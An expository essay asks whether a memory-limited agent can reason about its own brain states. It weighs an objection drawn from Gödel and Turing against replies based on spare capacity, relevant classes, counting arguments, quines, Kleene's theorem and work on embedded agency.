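# Can an agent with limited memory reason about the possible states of its own brain? The objection from Gödel and Turing

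## The objection, the two replies and the ideas they use

Epistemologists often picture an ideal reasoner as a Bayesian, someone who considers every way the world might be, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. But a reasoner with a brain is part of the world, so the ways the world might be include the ways its brain might be. Can a brain of limited size take account of those too? The question belongs to both epistemology and the theory of computation, where Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that there are limits to what formal systems can prove and what programs can compute.

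### A bookkeeper who may be tired

Suppose a bookkeeper adds up a long column at the end of a shift and gets 4,310. How much she should trust the total depends partly on the column and partly on the state of her brain. She may be tired, have dropped a digit she meant to carry, or have forgotten that she skipped a page. If she ignores these possibilities, she will be too sure of her sum.

To make this exact, we can model her brain as a memory of n bits, each set to 0 or 1. A *state* is one setting of all n bits, so there are 2^n possible states. Two bits have four states, and ten have 1,024. Real neurons are more complicated than bits, but the argument only requires a memory with a finite number of distinct states.

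Two bits are enough to show the method. The first is 1 when she is tired, and the second is 1 when she has dropped a digit.

| State | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | rested, digit carried | 0.76 |
| 01 | rested, digit dropped | 0.04 |
| 10 | tired, digit carried | 0.12 |
| 11 | tired, digit dropped | 0.08 |

"I am tired" is true in states 10 and 11 and false in the other two, so in the calculation it is the set {10, 11}, with probability 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. Any claim that is true in some of her possible states and false in the rest is a proposition about her own state, and works the same way. If a colleague finds the dropped digit, she can rule out 00 and 10. She scales up the remaining probabilities, 0.04 and 0.08, so that they sum to 1, and the probability that she is tired rises from 0.20 to 2/3.

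Wei Dai's *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* (2009) explains Bayesian reasoning in this way, with entire histories of the world in place of the four states. The histories include the observers who live in them, and Dai groups together those that an observer cannot tell apart with the information she has. He also assumes that observers have perfect memory, to avoid a separate puzzle about counting observers. That assumption would remove the bookkeeper's whole difficulty, since her memory is one of the things she is unsure about.

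Her doubt is reasonable. Orseau and Ring, who study artificial agents, asked when an agent could trust its own memory if something else could alter it. They showed that a deterministic agent is then easy to deceive, and that in some cases even a simple agent that randomises can do better by an arbitrarily large margin.

### The objection and the replies

In plain terms, the strongest form of the objection is that the bookkeeper has too little memory to reason ideally about her total. She would have to consider each state that her brain might be in. Her memory has n bits, and describing one of its states generally takes all n. A single description would leave no memory for reasoning, and there are 2^n states to describe.

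That number becomes unmanageable even for a small memory. In a paper on AI agents in a finite universe, Hibbard cites a physical estimate that our universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information. A memory of 400 bits, enough for fifty characters of plain text, has about 2.6 × 10^120 possible states, so a list with one bit for each state would not fit in the universe.

The objector adds that extra memory would not help, because it would be part of her brain and have states that she would also have to describe. Writing the description down would also change the brain it describes. The objector thinks these problems follow from a theorem. On this view, Gödel and Turing used diagonal arguments to show that a system powerful enough to refer to itself cannot describe itself completely, so no clever method of storage could rescue the ideal.

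Defenders of the ideal have two replies.

*Spare capacity.* The agent may have memory that the part of it under description does not take up. It can keep the description there.

Few of the differences between an agent's brain states matter to any given question it faces. The agent can group the states into *relevant classes*, such as "tired" and "rested", so that differences within a class don't affect the answer. It can then reason about the classes.

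### The diagonal argument

A diagonal argument is a proof that builds an item differing from the first listed item in the first place, from the second in the second, and so on, so that the list cannot contain it. Take four strings of four bits:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| String 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| String 3 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
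| String 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The bold digits are 0110. Changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0 gives 1001. This new string differs from string 1 in place 1, from string 2 in place 2, and so on down the list, so it is not on the list. The same method would produce a missing string for any list of four such strings.

But the recipe needs a separate place for every row. There are sixteen strings of four bits, so if the list contains all of them, the diagonal runs out of places at row four, and the string 1001 appears further down the list. Georg Cantor, who published the argument in 1891, applied it to infinitely long strings, which have a place for every row. A full list of the states of an n-bit memory has 2^n rows but only n places. The diagonal argument in this basic form therefore does not show that every list of an agent's states must leave one out. To use diagonal reasoning against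 the bookkeeper, the objector needs a different table, with as many columns as rows.

### What Turing and Gödel proved

Turing's table lists programs along one side and inputs along the other. His halting theorem, in its modern form, is that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Running the program and waiting settles the question only if it does stop. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will halt if such a number exists and otherwise run for ever, and nobody knows which. The proof assumes that a perfect decider exists and builds a program that calls it and does the opposite of what it predicts. The theorem excludes only a single method that works in every case, and many particular programs are still easy to judge.

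Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences from them. A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a sentence and its denial in it. In its modern version, the theorem applies to any consistent system that can express a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. Any such system has a sentence of arithmetic that it neither proves nor refutes. Gödel found such a sentence by coding sentences and proofs as numbers, which let him write an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system".

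Popular accounts tend to drop the conditions. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* states that no formal system "advanced enough to be useful" can prove every true statement. This omits the condition that the system be consistent, which matters because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the true ones.

### Does any of this touch a finite agent?

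Gödel's and Turing's results do not automatically apply to an agent with limited memory. Turing's machines have an unlimited tape, and Gödel's coding uses infinitely many numbers. A commenter on the online essay *Strange Loops* pointed out that a data type with only finitely many values would not support Gödel's numbering of sentences.

Whether a machine with limited memory, fixed rules and no input will halt is decidable in principle. Take a machine with three bits of memory, which has eight possible states. If it is still running after eight steps, it has passed through nine states, counting the first, so it has repeated at least one and will loop forever. Anyone who watches it for eight steps therefore knows whether it will ever halt. In the comments on *Grounding self-reference paradoxes in reality*, a reader asked whether one could prove anything at all about a finite system that follows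 finite rules for finitely many steps. In principle, yes, but the watcher needs enough memory and time. Following the three-bit machine takes three bits of the watcher's own memory, plus a counter, and for a machine of 400 bits the wait could run to 2^400 steps. The remaining obstacle is a shortage of memory and time, not the undecidability that the objector took from Turing.

Hibbard goes further and argues that infinite tapes and Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) only add unnecessary complexity to the theory of artificial agents. He proposes a consistent logical theory for agents in a finite universe. The theory is also complete, meaning that it proves or disproves every sentence it can express.

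Gödel's theorem can still apply, however, because an agent with a small memory can reason in a system whose subject matter is infinite, as a schoolchild does on learning that there is no largest number. If the agent draws its beliefs about itself from such a system, the incompleteness theorem applies to what it can prove. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worry about this kind of agent, which considers rewriting its own program and so must reason about its own behaviour or that of a more powerful successor. They list the halting problem, Gödel's theorems, Russell's paradox and Tarski's proof that a formal language cannot define its own truth as cases where too much power to reason about oneself soon leads to inconsistency. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, reports a known theorem that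 a suitably idealised mechanical knower, capable of logic, arithmetic and self-reflection, cannot know which machine represents its own knowledge. The proofs depend on further assumptions about what the knower knows, and Alexander's paper relaxes one of them.

These are serious results, but they limit what an agent can consistently prove or know, and none of them involves counting bits. Neither does the older philosophical debate about Gödel and the mind. Schwarz sets out its best-known argument as follows. Suppose my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine. Then a program could list the mathematical sentences that I can see to be true, and Gödel's theorem supplies a true sentence that does not follow from them. But I can see that this sentence is true by following Gödel's reasoning, so it must be on the list, which is a contradiction. Schwarz thinks the argument fails because it assumes that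 people can reason coherently about their own mathematical attitudes.

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion. In Koellner's account, he held that either no machine can match the human mind or there are mathematical truths that an idealised human mind could never prove. He did describe the brain as a finite machine made of neurons and their connections. But the mind in his conclusion is idealised, free of the ordinary limits on time and memory, and those limits are the bookkeeper's whole problem. Using Gödel in an argument about storage therefore requires a further step.

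### Where the argument comes from, and four questions in it

The objection and its two replies do not seem to originate in a single text. The argument as given here draws on several sources, most of which were about other subjects.

The closest thing to a direct exchange took place on a mailing list in 2001, over a paper on disagreement by the economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen. The background was Robert Aumann's theorem that two Bayesians who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree about a question once their opinions on it are common knowledge. Adams (2001), in *Re: How You Do Not Tell the Truth*, answered that people are not good Bayesians because they cannot do the computing. A good Bayesian would have to be logically omniscient, which means she would know everything that follows from her beliefs. He added that people rebuild their memories as they go, so if Mary tells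 John she saw something, John may later remember seeing it himself.

Hanson (2001), replying under the same title, denied that a Bayesian must be logically omniscient. He cited work by Garber in support, but granted that even Garber's reasoner would need "heroic computational abilities". Hanson (1997), in *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, had already described would-be Bayesians who fall short of the ideal but can reason abstractly about their shortcomings. They consider their average bias and do not need to list the conditions that produce it. This comes close to the reply from relevant classes, but neither Hanson nor Adams discussed brain states or mentioned Gödel or Turing.

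With parts from so many places, the objection runs together four questions that could well have different answers.

1. *How much storage does it take?* Holding a description of one state is a much smaller job than holding a separate probability for every state. Cheaper formats also exist. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* compares a list of all the world's states with a causal diagram, which records only what directly influences what. If each thing has few direct influences, the diagram grows in proportion to the size of the world, while the list grows exponentially. Even the diagram is too big for an agent inside that world to store directly.

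2. *Does self-description run into a regress?* A description that sits in the agent's memory is part of that memory, so a complete one would apparently have to include a description of itself, and then of that description, without end. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* offers a way round, a model that works out details only on request. Such a model can represent a world larger than itself, even a world with the model in it, but some requests may have no computable answer.

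3. *Can an agent predict its own answers?* The bookkeeper might possess a perfect description of her own brain, with room to spare, and still be unable to announce in advance what she will say next, if she is the sort of person who says the opposite of whatever anyone announces.

4. *Can an agent's beliefs cover a world that contains those beliefs?* MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, from a research institute that works on the theory of artificial agents, includes among its problems that an agent must fit its model of itself into its model of the world. For the bookkeeper, the possible states of the world differ in how tired she is and also in how probable she thinks it that she is tired, and she would need probabilities for those differences as well.

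## How much memory it takes to describe one's own states

For the bookkeeper, "describing her own states" could mean several tasks, some of which take far more memory than others. She might only have to name the set of all her possible states, or she might have to specify one state exactly, hold a proposition about her state, or keep a separate probability for every state. The storage objection, that she lacks the memory to describe her own possible states, is much weaker for the tasks that need little memory.

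### Four tasks and their costs

An agent with n bits of memory can name the whole set of her possible states by writing "all strings of n bits" and filling in the value of n. The words take the same amount of space whatever the size of her memory. The number takes about log2 n bits, roughly the number of binary digits in n. Ten, for example, is 1010 in binary, which has four digits.

Specifying one arbitrary state takes n bits, one for each place.

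A proposition about her state is a set of states, so she can store it as 2^n bits, with a 1 for each state where it is true and a 0 for each state where it is false. Each state can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2^(2^n) propositions, and any code that can express them all needs at least 2^n bits for some of them.

Suppose each probability takes r bits. The bookkeeper's original table gave probabilities to the nearest hundredth, so each had 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00. Seven bits can represent 128 values, so the figures here use r = 7.

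| Task | Bits needed | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the set of all states | about log2 n, plus a constant | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Specify one arbitrary state | n | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hold an arbitrary proposition about one's state | 2^n | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Hold a probability for every state | about r × 2^n | 28 | 56 | 7,168 |

The figures for naming the set count the binary digits of n and leave out the constant.

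Even the four probabilities in the bookkeeper's table take 28 bits to store, or 21 if she omits the last one and calculates it from the others. She can write them on paper, but they would not fit in the two-bit memory they describe.

The gap between these memory requirements grows quickly as the memory gets larger. For a memory of 400 bits, the phrase "all strings of 400 bits" describes every possible state, and the number 400 takes only nine binary digits to write. Describing one particular state takes 400 bits. Only an arbitrary proposition about the states, or a list of probabilities for all of them, needs 2^400 bits or more, which would not fit in the universe according to the physical estimate that Hibbard cites.

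If the agent only has to go through her 2^n possible states one by one, she doesn't need room for all the descriptions at once, though the objector's remark suggests she does. She can use a counter that overwrites each state with the next, as a car's odometer does. A ten-bit counter can go through all 1,024 states this way, but it takes many steps.

The memory needed for the probabilities is also a worst case. If her ten bits were independent, she could store one probability for each bit, using 70 bits in total, and multiply them to get the probability of any state. But the two bits in her own table are not independent, since she drops a digit 40% of the time when she is tired (0.08 out of 0.20) and only 5% of the time when she is rested (0.04 out of 0.80).

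### A full description in part of the memory

Suppose she uses m bits of her memory to describe one state, where m is smaller than n. Those bits have 2^m possible settings. Whatever code she uses, each setting describes at most one state, so at least 2^n − 2^m of her 2^n states have no description.

An agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If she sets aside nine bits to describe them, she can describe at most 512, or half. If she sets aside five, she can describe at most 32, about 3%.

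The objector is right that extra memory does not help if she has to describe the extra memory as well. If she always sets aside half her memory for descriptions, a ten-bit memory lets her describe one in 32 of its possible states, and a twenty-bit memory only one in 1,024. *The World Is Bigger!*, a paper on artificial agents that keep learning throughout their lives, sets out a formal problem in which agents face a similar predicament. Earlier versions of the problem imposed a limit on the agent's capacity from outside, which the paper criticises as potentially ad hoc. In its own version, an agent of any capacity is constrained because it is part of its environment.

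The same limit applies to anyone else who describes the bookkeeper's memory. A colleague who uses nine bits to describe her ten-bit memory also misses at least half of its states. Unlike her, he can use more bits without enlarging the memory he is describing.

The limit still allows some complete self-descriptions. For example, the first two bits of a three-bit memory can describe all three if the code reads them as "these two bits, followed by 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise by 0".

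| First two bits | State they describe | State they wrongly describe as that one |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 011 | 010 |
| 10 | 101 | 100 |
| 11 | 110 | 111 |

In the four states 000, 011, 101 and 110, two bits of the memory correctly describe all three bits, including themselves, without an endless series of smaller copies. In the other four states, the same code gives a wrong description. No two-bit code can correctly describe more than four of the eight states.

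### States with short descriptions

So far every description has had the same length. If she lets the length vary, she can describe some states much more briefly. For example, "a thousand 0s" describes a state of a thousand bits. If the second half of a state repeats the first, she can write the first five hundred bits and add "twice". Programmers call such strings compressible. Could a clever enough code make all of her states compressible?

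At least one n-bit state has no description shorter than itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one, so there aren't enough to describe every state. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) proves this for every description system, meaning any rule that maps descriptions to the strings they describe. Switching to a new code may change which states have shorter descriptions, but it can't give one to every state.

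Few states can be described in many fewer bits than they contain. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves this by counting the descriptions that are more than k bits shorter than an n-bit state. There are only 2^(n−k) − 1 of them, so fewer than one state in 2^k can have one. For a ten-bit memory and k = 3, these descriptions have six bits or fewer, and there are 127 of them, just under one eighth of the 1,024 possible states. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives the case of k = 7, where the share is below 1%. This holds whether the memory has 400 bits or a billion.

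According to the lecture notes, this count overestimates how many states can be compressed, because some short programs never halt, some print a string of the wrong length, and some print the same string as another program. No state takes much more than n bits to describe, because the agent can always write "print" followed by the state itself.

However, counting gives every setting of the memory equal weight, and a working brain may never enter most of them. The states it does enter may be structured enough to compress. A commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* pointed out that people compress files every day, even though most strings of bits look like noise, because photographs and recordings of the real world have a lot of structure.

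*Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort*, a paper on a sorting method, uses the general result that anyone given a set can specify a member by its position in a list of the set, which takes about log2 of the set's size in bits. Suppose that exactly one of the bookkeeper's ten bits is 1 at any time. Then she has ten possible states instead of 1,024, and she can specify one with four bits instead of ten. The paper also gives the matching limit, that most members of a set cannot be specified with far fewer bits than this.

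But she can use the four-bit code only if she is sure that her brain stays within those ten states. If tiredness can switch on a second bit, the code has no description for the resulting state, which may be the one she ought to worry about.

### The proposition she believes in no state

The size of her memory also limits what she can believe about her own state. Suppose each state of her memory determines one proposition that she believes about her state. A two-bit memory has four states, so she can ever believe at most four of the sixteen propositions about her state, one for each set of states. With three bits she can believe at most 8 of 256, and with ten bits at most 1,024 of about 1.8 × 10^308.

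This proves that she misses some propositions without identifying any of them. To find one, we can use a diagonal argument. The states can serve as both the rows and the columns of its table. Take the following beliefs, where the columns show the states in which each belief would be true:

| State s | Her belief, B(s) | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | {00, 01}, "I am rested" | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
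| 01 | {10}, "I am tired and carried the digit" | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | {10, 11}, "I am tired" | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| 11 | empty, a contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The bold digits show whether her belief in each state is true in that state. It is true in states 00 and 10 and false in states 01 and 11. Let D be the set of states s that are not in B(s). These are the states in which her belief is false, so D = {01, 11}. None of the four rows is {01, 11}, so there is no state in which she believes D.

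The same thing happens whatever her beliefs are. Suppose that in some state d she believed D, so that B(d) = D. By the definition of D, state d is in D exactly when it is not in B(d). But B(d) is D, so d would be in D exactly when it was not in D, which is impossible. D amounts to "what I now believe about my state is false", and if she believed that, her belief would be true exactly if it were false.

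D can still be an ordinary proposition. The second bit of her memory is 1 when she has dropped a digit, so {01, 11} is also "I have dropped a digit", which is what she most needs to know about her total. She could easily have had a brain that lets her believe it. Suppose her belief in state 11 were {01, 11} instead of the contradiction. When she was tired and had dropped a digit, she would then correctly believe that she had dropped one. But this would also make her right in state 11, so the new D would be {01}, and she would never believe "I am rested and have dropped a digit". For each way of assigning beliefs to states, the argument finds a proposition that she never believes. It does not show that any particular proposition is unbelievable under every assignment.

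The example allows her one belief in each state. If she could hold several at once, D might be among them. The argument would then apply to the set of states that her beliefs, taken together, have not ruled out. In state 11 her beliefs are contradictory, so she has ruled out every state. That set is not exactly D in any state.

Very little of this depends on introspection. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) compares the amount of self-reference in several diagonal proofs. The self-reference is literal in Russell's paradox, which concerns sets that could be members of themselves, but indirect in Cantor's theorem about sets of numbers, where each number only labels a set that may or may not contain it. The bookkeeper's table is like Cantor's, with states as labels. Her colleague, if he also had two bits of memory, would miss at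 least twelve of the sixteen propositions about her state.

This result is also much weaker than Turing's. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that the contradiction in the halting theorem comes from assuming that some machine could compute the whole table of programs and inputs. The bookkeeper's table has only sixteen entries, so anyone can compute it without contradiction. It just has too few rows, because four states cannot supply sixteen different beliefs.

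### Reasoning about a set without listing it

She can still reason about all her states at once, because a proof about a set does not need a list of its members. Suppose she keeps one bit of her memory as a check and sets it so that the total number of 1s is always even. If a single bit then flips by accident, the number of 1s changes by one and becomes odd, so she can detect the flip by checking whether the number is odd. This argument covers every state she could start from, in a memory of any size, without describing any of them individually. For a memory of 400 bits, it covers about 10^120 states.

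She can find some probabilities in the same way. Suppose she has no check bit and thinks every state is equally probable. She can pair each state with the one that differs from it only in the first bit. One member of each pair has an even number of 1s and the other has an odd number, so she can work out that the probability of an even number is exactly 1/2 without storing a probability for each state.

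This works because "the number of 1s is even" is a short rule. Listing its answer for every state of an n-bit memory would take 2^n bits. Most propositions have no such rule, for the same reason that most states have no short description. A proposition about a ten-bit memory is a string of 1,024 answers, and fewer than one in 128 of those strings have a description more than seven bits shorter. The bookkeeper can reason about the propositions with short rules and, given enough memory, about a few of the others. She cannot be an ideal reasoner who must be ready to consider every proposition.

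Another commenter on MIRI's essay put the limit in much the same place. The commenter wrote that a finite universe has room to work with a finite set of hypotheses, but generally not with the full Boolean algebra over them, which contains every combination that "and", "or" and "not" can make. The commenter concluded that an ideal of this kind has almost nothing to offer an agent inside the world. Someone replied that the ideal is like perfect chess. No computer can search every line of play to the end, but searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works decently. The commenter objected that many methods approach the same ideal in the limit, and the ideal does not explain why one does well when cut short and another does badly. That seems right to me as a point about explanation, but the bookkeeper's parity proof gives the exact answer and is not a shortened version of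 an impossible calculation.

### The storage objection in *Embedded World-Models*

The storage objection appears in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that includes the material from their 2018 MIRI essay *Embedded World-Models*. They compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand, so she is smaller than it.

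An agent larger than its environment, they write, can hold an exact model of it, think through the results of every course of action, and, if it is unsure what the environment is like, keep every possibility in mind. An agent inside the environment can't do any of these in a straightforward way. One reason is that a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the whole agent and so couldn't fit inside its head.

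That reason concerns specifying one state, which takes n bits. It does not depend on the number of possible states, and it would apply even to an agent with no uncertainty. The counting limit supports it, although a small minority of states can have much shorter descriptions. The reason does not depend on Gödel or Turing either. Demski and Garrabrant also discuss paradoxes of self-reference, but as a difficulty in addition to the problem of size.

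Holding every possibility in one's head is harder to match to one of the four tasks. It takes at least 2^n bits if it means storing a separate entry for each possible state, but a short rule may be enough if it means having some way to cover them all.

The difference matters because of a condition Demski and Garrabrant call realizability, which requires the agent to start by giving the true state of the world a probability above zero. They warn that without realizability, an agent's probabilities may swing back and forth for ever and its estimates may be arbitrarily bad. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the bookkeeper lists 512 of her 1,024 states and gives the rest zero probability. If she is in one of the unlisted states, no evidence will lead her to it. She could instead adopt the rule "all 1,024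 states are equally probable", which gives her actual state a probability of 1/1,024 even if she has no room to write that state down.

When she receives evidence, she can store it next to the rule and work out the probabilities only when she needs them. The memory she uses then grows with the amount of evidence, not the number of states. But she may have to do more calculation, since finding the probability of a single proposition could mean checking every state against everything she has learned.

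Later in the survey, Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than the world might still contain the right model of it, by knowing the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They do not think this rescues the Bayesian ideal, which requires logical omniscience. They call doubt about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. A bookkeeper with a short rule and a pile of evidence has this kind of doubt about her own brain, even if everything she has stored is correct.

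Readers of the essay questioned how much the size argument proves. One doubted that the three impossibilities follow and asked what assumptions lay behind them. Another asked why the agent could not use a low-resolution simulation of itself, as people do when they imagine how a conversation will go. The reply was that the agent would then need to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which again requires an account of logical uncertainty. The size argument is strongest against a model that is exact "in every detail", and a low-resolution simulation leaves some of the detail out.

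## Whether a program can contain and know its own description

According to the regress argument, a full description of the bookkeeper's memory, held in that memory, would have to describe itself, then its description of itself, and so on without end. If the argument were sound, it would rule out a complete self-description however much memory the agent had, whereas the size argument applies only to an agent with too little.

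Rob Bensinger makes this argument in a footnote to *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), an essay on how an artificial reasoner could treat its own computations as events in the physical world. His imaginary reasoner, Cai, starts out believing that the world is a grid of nine tiles and that Cai is the black tile in the middle. One tile is far too simple to do Cai's reasoning, so Cai's picture of itself leaves out nearly everything. Bensinger thinks the regress makes this omission unsurprising.

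### Royce's map

The philosopher Josiah Royce gave the regress its best-known illustration in 1899, in *The World and the Individual*. He imagined a perfect map of England drawn on a levelled patch of English soil. Because the map is part of England, it has to show itself, and the map on the map, and so on. Royce used the map as an example of something with infinitely many parts that a single plan defines completely, and he did not conclude that such a map was impossible.

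Such a map could exist only if soil could be divided without limit. Suppose England is 600 kilometres long and the scale is 1 to 1,000. The map is then 600 metres long, its picture of itself is 60 centimetres long, and the next one is 0.6 millimetres long. The fifth map in the series is 0.6 nanometres long, about the width of a few atoms, so real soil could not hold the necessary detail from about that map onwards. In continuous soil, every map could be exact, and the series would shrink towards a single point representing the spot it lay on.

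A reader of Demski and Garrabrant's survey objected to their remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head, noting that in the continuous case, many fractals contain exact miniatures of themselves. Another reader answered that computers have finite memory. A fractal's miniature can be exact because part of an infinite set can have as many elements as the whole, but part of a finite set always has fewer.

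A strip of eight squares, each black or white, shows how restrictive this is. The first four squares serve as a half-scale map of the whole strip, so each of them represents two squares. A single map square can't correctly represent a pair with one black and one white square. Of the 256 possible strips, only the all-black and all-white ones contain a perfect map of this kind.

But these are all pictures, in which each part stands for a part of the thing pictured. A description doesn't need a separate part for each part of what it describes. For example, "the colours alternate, starting with black" describes every square in a strip of eight, though no part of the phrase stands for the fifth square.

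### A program that prints itself

Programmers use this freedom to write programs that print their own text. They call them quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```
t = "print('t =', repr(t)); print(t)"
print('t =', repr(t)); print(t)
```

Line 1 stores a text under the name `t` and does nothing else with it. The text is the same as line 2.

The first command on line 2 prints `t =` followed by the stored text in quotation marks, which `repr` adds, reproducing line 1. The second prints the stored text unchanged, reproducing line 2, so the output matches the program character for character.

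The program contains the same text twice, in line 1 as data for the computer to copy and in line 2 as instructions for it to carry out. Line 1 describes line 2 but not itself. Line 2 can reproduce line 1 by adding a name and quotation marks to the stored text, so line 1 needs no description of its own and the regress doesn't arise.

The text has 31 characters. The program contains two copies of it, plus six characters for the name, equals sign, spaces and quotation marks, for a total of 68 without the line break. A longer program can contain its own description in the same way. If its useful part has 10,000 characters, the self-describing version has a little over 20,000.

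A program can avoid the doubling by storing the text once and adding a short command to run it. That moves some of the work to the software that runs Python. Neither version prints that software, which is a far longer program. If it counts as part of the agent, a complete self-description has to include it and becomes much longer.

### Kleene's theorem and von Neumann's machine

A program can do more with its own text than print it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, applies to any task that a program could perform if it were given the text of a program along with its usual input. Kleene proved that some program performs that task on its own text without being given that text. For example, one program counts its own characters, and another checks whether a file contains a copy of itself. The stored text of such a program includes instructions to rebuild the whole program from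 `t` and then perform the task on the result.

Logicians often use an equivalent form of Kleene's theorem. Suppose a mechanical rule f turns every program into a program. Then there is a program e such that e and f(e) behave identically, even if their texts differ. This makes e a fixed point of f in terms of behaviour. One such e works out its own text, applies f to it, and runs the result.

The programs e and f(e) behave the same even if f adds the command "then print hello" to the end of every program, because e never finishes. It rebuilds itself, adds the command and runs the result, which begins by running e again, so neither e nor f(e) ever reaches the command. Kleene's programs have as much memory as they need, but on a real computer e would soon run out. A finite agent can use his construction only if it has room for the doubled text and for its work on that text.

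In the late 1940s John von Neumann used the same device to design a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine builds whatever its tape describes. The tape describes only the machine, because having to describe itself as well would bring back the regress. One component reads the tape as instructions and builds a new machine. Another copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. Living cells treat DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

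### A proof that nothing can be aware of itself

The regress still appears in proofs. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey theorems about what artificial agents can't do and add a short one of their own. They define being aware of something as observing it and modelling it predictively, and they claim that no process can be aware of itself. If one were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of its awareness, then of that further awareness, and so on for ever, which finite resources do not allow.

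The proof doesn't justify its step from "it is aware of its awareness" to "it has a further awareness". Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that every process uses some minimum amount of resources, so an agent couldn't run an infinite chain of separate processes. But none of their six assumptions implies that each awareness is a separate process. A single act of modelling might cover the whole process, including itself, just as the two print commands in the Python example reproduce the whole program, including themselves.

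A program that prints its own text does not thereby observe itself running, so self-printing does not refute the claim. However, Brcic and Yampolskiy also describe a model as simpler than the process it models. A simpler model leaves something out, and if it leaves itself out, the chain ends after one step. They also assume that information takes time to travel. A process that checks, each second, what it did during the previous second checks each of its own checks one second late, and it never does more than a fixed amount of work at once.

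Brcic and Yampolskiy use their claim to derive a theorem that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They draw an arrow from each process to whatever it is aware of. If no arrow points to some process, the agent is unaware of that process. Otherwise, they treat a connected group of processes as one large process and argue that it can't be aware of itself, so this part of the proof has the same gap. Suppose an agent has just two processes, each monitoring the other. The agent is aware of both, and can only be unaware of the pair as a unit. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether arrows can form loops like this, and they call their result a proof sketch. Real agents probably do have processes they are unaware of, but the counting limit is a better reason to think so.

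### The program and the running state

Commenters on Bensinger's essay disagreed about how completely a self-printing program describes itself. One called the footnote "obviously false", since an agent's model could include an exact description of the agent by quining. Another replied that a quine prints only its source code and leaves out the machine's registers, the contents of its main memory and its voltages. The first commenter thought this objection would count against every self-representation, because there is always a lower level to describe, down to quarks. The second answered that many questions about oneself cannot be answered from source code alone. For example, finding out why a neural network failed at a task probably requires examining the trained network in memory as well as the code that trained it.

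The second commenter has the stronger argument, because a full description of a program can leave its running state entirely undetermined. This is true even when both are at the same level of detail, as strings of bits in the same memory, so the argument doesn't depend on quarks. For example, a machine with a ten-bit counter might run the program "add 1 every second, and go back to 0 after 1,023". The program is the same in all 1,024 states of the counter, so knowing it rules out none of them. Similarly, the bookkeeper follows the same rules of addition whether she is tired or rested, so she could recite them perfectly and still not know whether she had dropped a digit.

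A self-describing program can include its state in the description if the state is simple enough. Suppose the program sits in a large memory whose other cells all hold 0. Its stored text could add "and every other cell is 0" to describe the whole memory, including the text itself. But the description becomes wrong as soon as the program uses one of those cells for a calculation. One commenter granted that a cleverly chosen fixed point might let an agent represent everything about itself, including the representation, but thought that an agent with limited resources shouldn't bother.

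Another commenter pointed out that programs can easily read their own data while they run. This means that an agent can examine its state piece by piece, but not that it can hold all of it in mind at once.

A description of the program alone can still be useful. In the same discussion, a commenter described a proposed agent that has the text of its own program and a hypothesis about the program that runs the world. The agent looks for anything in the world that provably turns inputs into outputs the same way its own program does. It could find itself, or several copies of itself, without knowing beforehand what a transistor is. A reader asked whether the agent needed the exact text, since people can identify themselves with only an inexact and partly false model of themselves.

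### "What my program yields after t steps"

A deterministic agent seems able to get from its program to its state, because the program and the starting state determine every later state. If the agent has both and counts its steps, it can refer to its present state as "what my program yields after t steps". One of Bensinger's commenters similarly proposed that an agent could recover its full state at a past time by simulating itself up to that time.

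Such a name can be short. If a machine with 400 bits of memory starts with every bit at 0 and runs for a million steps, the step count takes only 20 bits, in addition to the text of the program. This is consistent with the counting limit, because the machine has entered at most about a million of its 2^400 states, and only those states get names.

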